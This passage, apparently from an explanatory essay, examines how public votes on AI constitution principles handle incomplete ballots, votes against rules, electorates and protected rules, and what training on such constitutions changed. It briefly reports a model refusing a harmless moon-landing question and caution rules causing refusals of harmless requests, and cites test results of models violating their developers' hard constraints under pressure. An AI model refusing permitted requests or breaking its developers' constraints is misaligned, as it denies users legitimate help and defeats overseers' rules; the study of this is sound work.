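A city voter who leaves a project blank had the chance to mark it, but most blanks on Polis are statements that the participant never saw. *Representation with Incomplete Votes* (Halpern, Kehne and colleagues, 2022) describes a Taiwanese consultation on ride-sharing that collected 197 comments, of which the average participant voted on about 11, or 5%. In 2023, the figure was about 14%.

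Counting approvals would then favour the statements that more people saw. A statement with 300 votes and 60% agreement has 180 approvals, while one with 139 votes and 95% agreement has only 132. Group-aware consensus avoids this by using agreement rates, but the missing votes still make a margin ambiguous. Suppose 118 of 139 votes on a statement are "Agree", a rate of 85%. If all 1,002 participants had voted on it, the rate could have been anywhere from 12% to 98%. A margin that allows for every possible missing vote is therefore useless, and a developer has to estimate the sampling error instead.

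Proportional methods need more information, because they depend on which statements the same people approve. Halpern and colleagues give an example with three statements and two places on the list. Half the voters approve only statement 1, and the other half approve only statements 2 and 3. Each half is large enough to be entitled to a place, so the list must include statement 1. But all three statements have 50% approval, so if nobody votes on more than one of them, the ballots can't show which statements share supporters. Picking two at random would leave out statement 1 a third of the time. If Polis had distributed the 2023 votes evenly, only about 19 participants would have voted on both statements in any given pair.

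Halpern and colleagues prove that, for some list lengths, if an organiser decides in advance which statements each participant sees, the number of participants needed grows at least with the eleventh power of the number of statements. Doubling the statements would multiply that minimum by about 2,000. They propose instead choosing each participant's statements based on the votes so far. In tests on Polis and Reddit data, this produced approximately proportional lists even though each person voted on a small fraction of the comments.

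*Diverse Committees with Incomplete or Inaccurate Approval Ballots* (Lindeboom, Grossi and colleagues, 2025) has a different aim, which is to leave as few voters as possible without a chosen statement they approve. At each step, new random samples of voters judge the statements already chosen and some of the remaining ones. The method then adds the statement approved by the most voters who approve none of those already chosen. For a list of fixed length, the number of answers needed grows only slightly faster than the number of candidate statements. The method also performed well in tests where some answers were missing and others were wrong.

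So incomplete ballots need not prevent a good selection, at least for a short list. Long lists are harder because the proofs behind both methods require each person to vote on more statements than the list will contain. For a list of 75 principles, that means at least 76 votes per person, twice the 2023 average.

The margin is also harder to calculate when earlier votes determine which statements later participants see, because one early vote can change which later votes are cast. Changing a few marks on the finished ballots and rerunning the selection method would miss this effect. To include it, a developer would have to simulate the whole consultation and make assumptions about how people would have voted on statements they never saw.

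### Votes against a rule

An approval ballot does not distinguish dislike from indifference. This may be acceptable for a park bench, because residents who dislike it can ignore it. Users cannot so easily ignore a behaviour rule that shapes every answer they get, so the case for counting votes against it is stronger.

Counting votes against a rule can change both the winner and the margin. Suppose 100 people vote on two rules. On the first, 62 agree and 38 disagree, while on the second, 60 agree and 40 pass. The first rule leads by 2 if only approvals count, but the second leads by 60 to 24 if disagreements are subtracted. A voter who switches from "Disagree" to "Agree" then also moves the score by two points instead of one.

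In *Proportional Committee Elections with Positive and Negative Votes*, Kraiczy, Papasotiropoulos and colleagues (2025) adapt Phragmén and Equal Shares to ballots with votes for and against items. They study two interpretations of a vote against an item. Under one, voters care as much about keeping out an item they dislike as about getting in one they like. A developer would have to choose an interpretation before calculating a margin, and should explain it to participants before they vote.

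Group-aware consensus treats "Disagree" and "Pass / Unsure" alike, which probably mattered little for most statements in 2023. Huang and colleagues scored each statement from 0 to 1 on how evenly it divided people, and the median score fell only from 0.25 to 0.23 when they adjusted for passes, which suggests that participants did not pass very often.

### Votes on wording that later changes

A city may adjust a project's design after the vote, but a behaviour rule consists entirely of its wording. In 2023, the researchers reworded "AI should be respectful" as an instruction to choose the most respectful response, which changed a requirement into a comparison. If both available responses are rude, the model can satisfy the instruction by choosing the less rude one.

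*C3AI* (Kyrychenko, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) gives some idea of how often rewording goes wrong. The researchers used a language model to turn 185 guidelines from earlier research into training principles, then checked the results by hand. About 88% needed no changes. They corrected "Choose the response that seems like a friend", for example, because the assistant, not the response, was supposed to seem like a friend.

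A developer can deal with this fairly easily by writing the training version before the vote and showing it beside the plain sentence. The margin would then apply to the words the developer uses.

### Who counts as a voter

A city vote has an obvious electorate, its residents, even if commuters and visitors also use what the city builds. An AI model may have users in most countries, and its behaviour also affects people who never use it. Huang and colleagues surveyed only US adults, partly because several team members lived in the United States, and warn that other populations might choose different principles.

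Bachmann and colleagues argue that everyone a system affects has a legitimate interest in it, but they leave open how to identify these people and how much weight to give each. They doubt that equal weight, the usual starting point in voting theory, always suits AI, because a system can affect some people far more than others. They think the weights should be chosen democratically, for example by a council that deliberates with expert advice.

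A wide margin in one electorate does not show that a rule would also win in a larger one. Suppose 80% of Americans and 50% of people elsewhere approve one behaviour rule, and 70% of both groups approve another. In a vote by 1,000 Americans, the first rule leads by 100 approvals. In a combined vote, it loses if people outside the United States have more than a third of the weight.

The dispute over the electorate can also be measured as a kind of margin. With ballots from several populations, a developer could calculate how much the weight given to each population would have to change before the list of winning rules changed. If the same rules won under every plausible set of weights, the dispute would matter less. If a rule won under only some of them, the developer could let it vary by country, though this would not suit a rule whose effects cross borders.

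### Protections that should not depend on a vote

If a rule against sexually harassing users had missed the 2023 cut-off by two votes, few people would accept that as a reason to drop it, and missing by two hundred would not be a better reason. The usual argument for constitutional rights is that they protect people even from a large majority, so the size of the majority cannot justify removing them. For a rule like the one against harassment, a vote margin could measure public support but should not decide whether the rule is adopted.

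Both kinds of vote have limits. City officials check projects before residents vote, so an illegal project never reaches the ballot and has no margin of victory. AI developers treat some rules as non-negotiable. Documents such as OpenAI's Model Spec contain "hard constraints" that models should obey whatever a user asks. But city officials work under laws they did not write, while a developer can largely decide for itself which rules to protect. It could use that power to keep inconvenient questions off the ballot, so it should publish its protected rules, with reasons, before the vote.

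Protected rules can change the margins of the others. In the ten-voter example, GreedyAV chooses items a and c. If the developer guarantees item b a place and counts its cost of 4 against the budget of 10, item a no longer fits, and the list becomes b, c and d. Item d is then chosen with only two approvals, even though a has six. Keeping protected rules outside the budget avoids this.

A developer could give minorities the power to block rules, instead of protecting particular rules. Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) study this for the choice of a single statement in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, using the proportional veto core. A statement cannot win if 30% of voters all prefer the same 70% of the possible statements to it. Smaller groups need to agree on a larger share of the alternatives to block a statement.

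In one of their examples, an AI system usually generates neutral statements but 1% of the time generates an insult to a minority. Any group of more than 1% of voters that prefers all the neutral statements can block the insult, even if a slight majority likes it.

This protects people better than a simple majority vote, but it does not replace rights. A group that makes up 1% of the population would have about ten members in a sample of 1,002, and a smaller group might have none. A power to block also cannot add a protection that most voters don't care about.

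### What changed in the models trained in 2023

Residents can see whether a playground their city funded gets built, but the effect of adopting a behaviour rule is much harder to observe. The most direct evidence from a public vote comes from Huang and colleagues, who trained one model on the public constitution and another on the Standard constitution, keeping everything else the same, including the training data, settings and random seeds. By their count, about half of the concepts in the two constitutions overlapped. The public one put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities.

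| Test | Public constitution | Standard constitution |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, questions on many academic subjects | 72.3% correct | 72.4% correct |
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 85.6% correct | 85.2% correct |
| Helpfulness, from human comparisons | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 |

The helpfulness figures are Elo scores, which summarise how often human raters preferred one model to another. The near-equal results suggest that using the public's principles did not make the model less capable. The principles may still have had other effects, since most of them have little to do with knowledge or arithmetic.

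The models differed more on BBQ, a test of whether a model relies on stereotypes when a question gives too little information to answer. The public model had lower bias scores on all nine social dimensions, and the gap was comparatively large for disability, which fits its constitution's emphasis on accessibility. But all nine results come from the same pair of models. Training several models on each constitution would show how much of the difference was due to chance.

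Raters also compared how harmful the models were, and the scores differed by 22 Elo points, equivalent to one model winning about 53 comparisons in 100. The paper calls the scale "harmlessness" in the text and "harmfulness" in the results table, so it is unclear which model the raters found safer.

The two models answered some prompts clearly differently. When the researchers asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model explained why scientists accept that it was real, and the Standard model refused to answer. The researchers wrote such prompts to bring out differences, so the examples don't show how common those differences are.

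Huang and colleagues say that none of their tests directly measures whether a model follows its constitution. They also replaced the whole constitution at once, so their comparison cannot show the effect of any single principle, including those that were only narrowly selected.

### Which principles models follow

Kyrychenko and colleagues tested principles one at a time. They trained two new versions of a small model based on Llama-3-8B, one using 58 principles from Anthropic's constitution and the other using a subset of 15. The original and both new versions answered the same 300 user messages. For each of the 58 principles, a separate copy of Llama-3-8B judged whether each new version's answer or the original's fitted the principle better. A win rate of 0.5 would mean that training made no difference.

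The average win rate was 0.455 for the version with 58 principles and 0.459 for the version with 15. By this measure, training on the principles made the models slightly worse at following them overall, though the results varied widely between principles.

| Principle | In the set of 15? | Trained on 58 | Trained on 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Aggression | Yes | 0.627 | 0.633 |
| Medical Advisory Caution | No | 0.620 | 0.633 |
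| Friendly Response | No | 0.257 | 0.233 |
| Humanity First | Yes | 0.247 | 0.243 |
| Ethical Sensitivity | Yes | 0.233 | 0.210 |

The version with 15 principles did well on medical caution, which was not in its constitution, and badly on "Humanity First", which was. The list was therefore a poor guide to which principles the model followed. Training on general caution may have been enough to make the model careful about medical advice.

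Kyrychenko and colleagues found that the models did better on principles about avoiding something than on principles about doing good, with exceptions such as the negatively phrased "Ethical Sensitivity". In a separate test, a language model used each principle to choose between two responses. The odds that it chose the one people preferred were 27% higher for positively phrased principles. The wording that best matches what people want may therefore be harder to train into a model. This matters for the 2023 constitution because more than half of its principles encouraged good behaviour.

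These models were small, as was the model that judged them, and the training conversations were all about avoiding harm. Larger models may follow positive principles much better, but recent tests of commercial models suggest that they still do not always follow their developers' guidelines. *SpecEval* (2025) used language models to judge whether answers complied with each statement in developers' published guidelines. The most and least consistent developers differed by nearly 20% in how reliably their models complied.

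*BMMS* (2026) tested whether models follow hard constraints when pressured to break them. GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model from April 2026, violated the constraints in OpenAI's own Model Spec 31.7% of the time, compared with 41.5% for the older GPT-4o. Two models from other developers violated them less often, 22.0% and 23.2% of the time, so writing a rule, or even calling it a hard constraint, did not ensure that the developer's own model followed it best.

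Constitutions can still have large effects. Bell and colleagues trained two versions of Mistral-7B, another small model, on the constitutions from their survey. The versions scored almost the same on MMLU, a standard test of ability, at 62.4% and 62.1%. But when the researchers gave both versions 100 prompts designed to provoke harmful answers, they found harmful or violent suggestions in 11% of the answers from the version trained on the more popular constitution and 37% of the answers from the other.

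### Measuring the vote and the effect separately

A rule's vote margin does not measure its behavioural effect, which is how much adding the rule to the list changes the model's behaviour. The model may already follow a rule that wins by hundreds of approvals, so adding it would have no effect, while a rule that wins by a single approval may change thousands of conversations.

A developer could measure the rule's effect by training two models that differ only in whether their constitution includes it, and giving both the same prompts. If 60% of answers follow the rule when the model is trained without it and 90% do when the model is trained with it, the effect is 30 percentage points. The developer would also need to test other behaviour, because a rule that makes a model more cautious could also make it refuse harmless requests. Leaving out one rule at a time would also reveal some conflicts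 between rules, since removing one may make the model follow another more often.

Small effects are hard to detect. With 300 prompts per model and about half of the answers complying, random error alone can produce a difference of eight percentage points. Reducing that to two points would take about 5,000 prompts per model. The developer would also have to repeat the training several times, because two models trained on the same constitution can behave differently by chance.

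Few developers would do this for 275 statements, but they can use the vote to narrow the set. Rules that win by a wide margin need testing only for compliance, and those that lose by a wide margin need no testing. For rules near the cut-off, the developer could compare models trained with and without them. If the behaviour is the same either way, there is little reason to hold a second vote on the rule. If a rule changes the model substantially, participants could see examples of both models' answers before they vote on it again.
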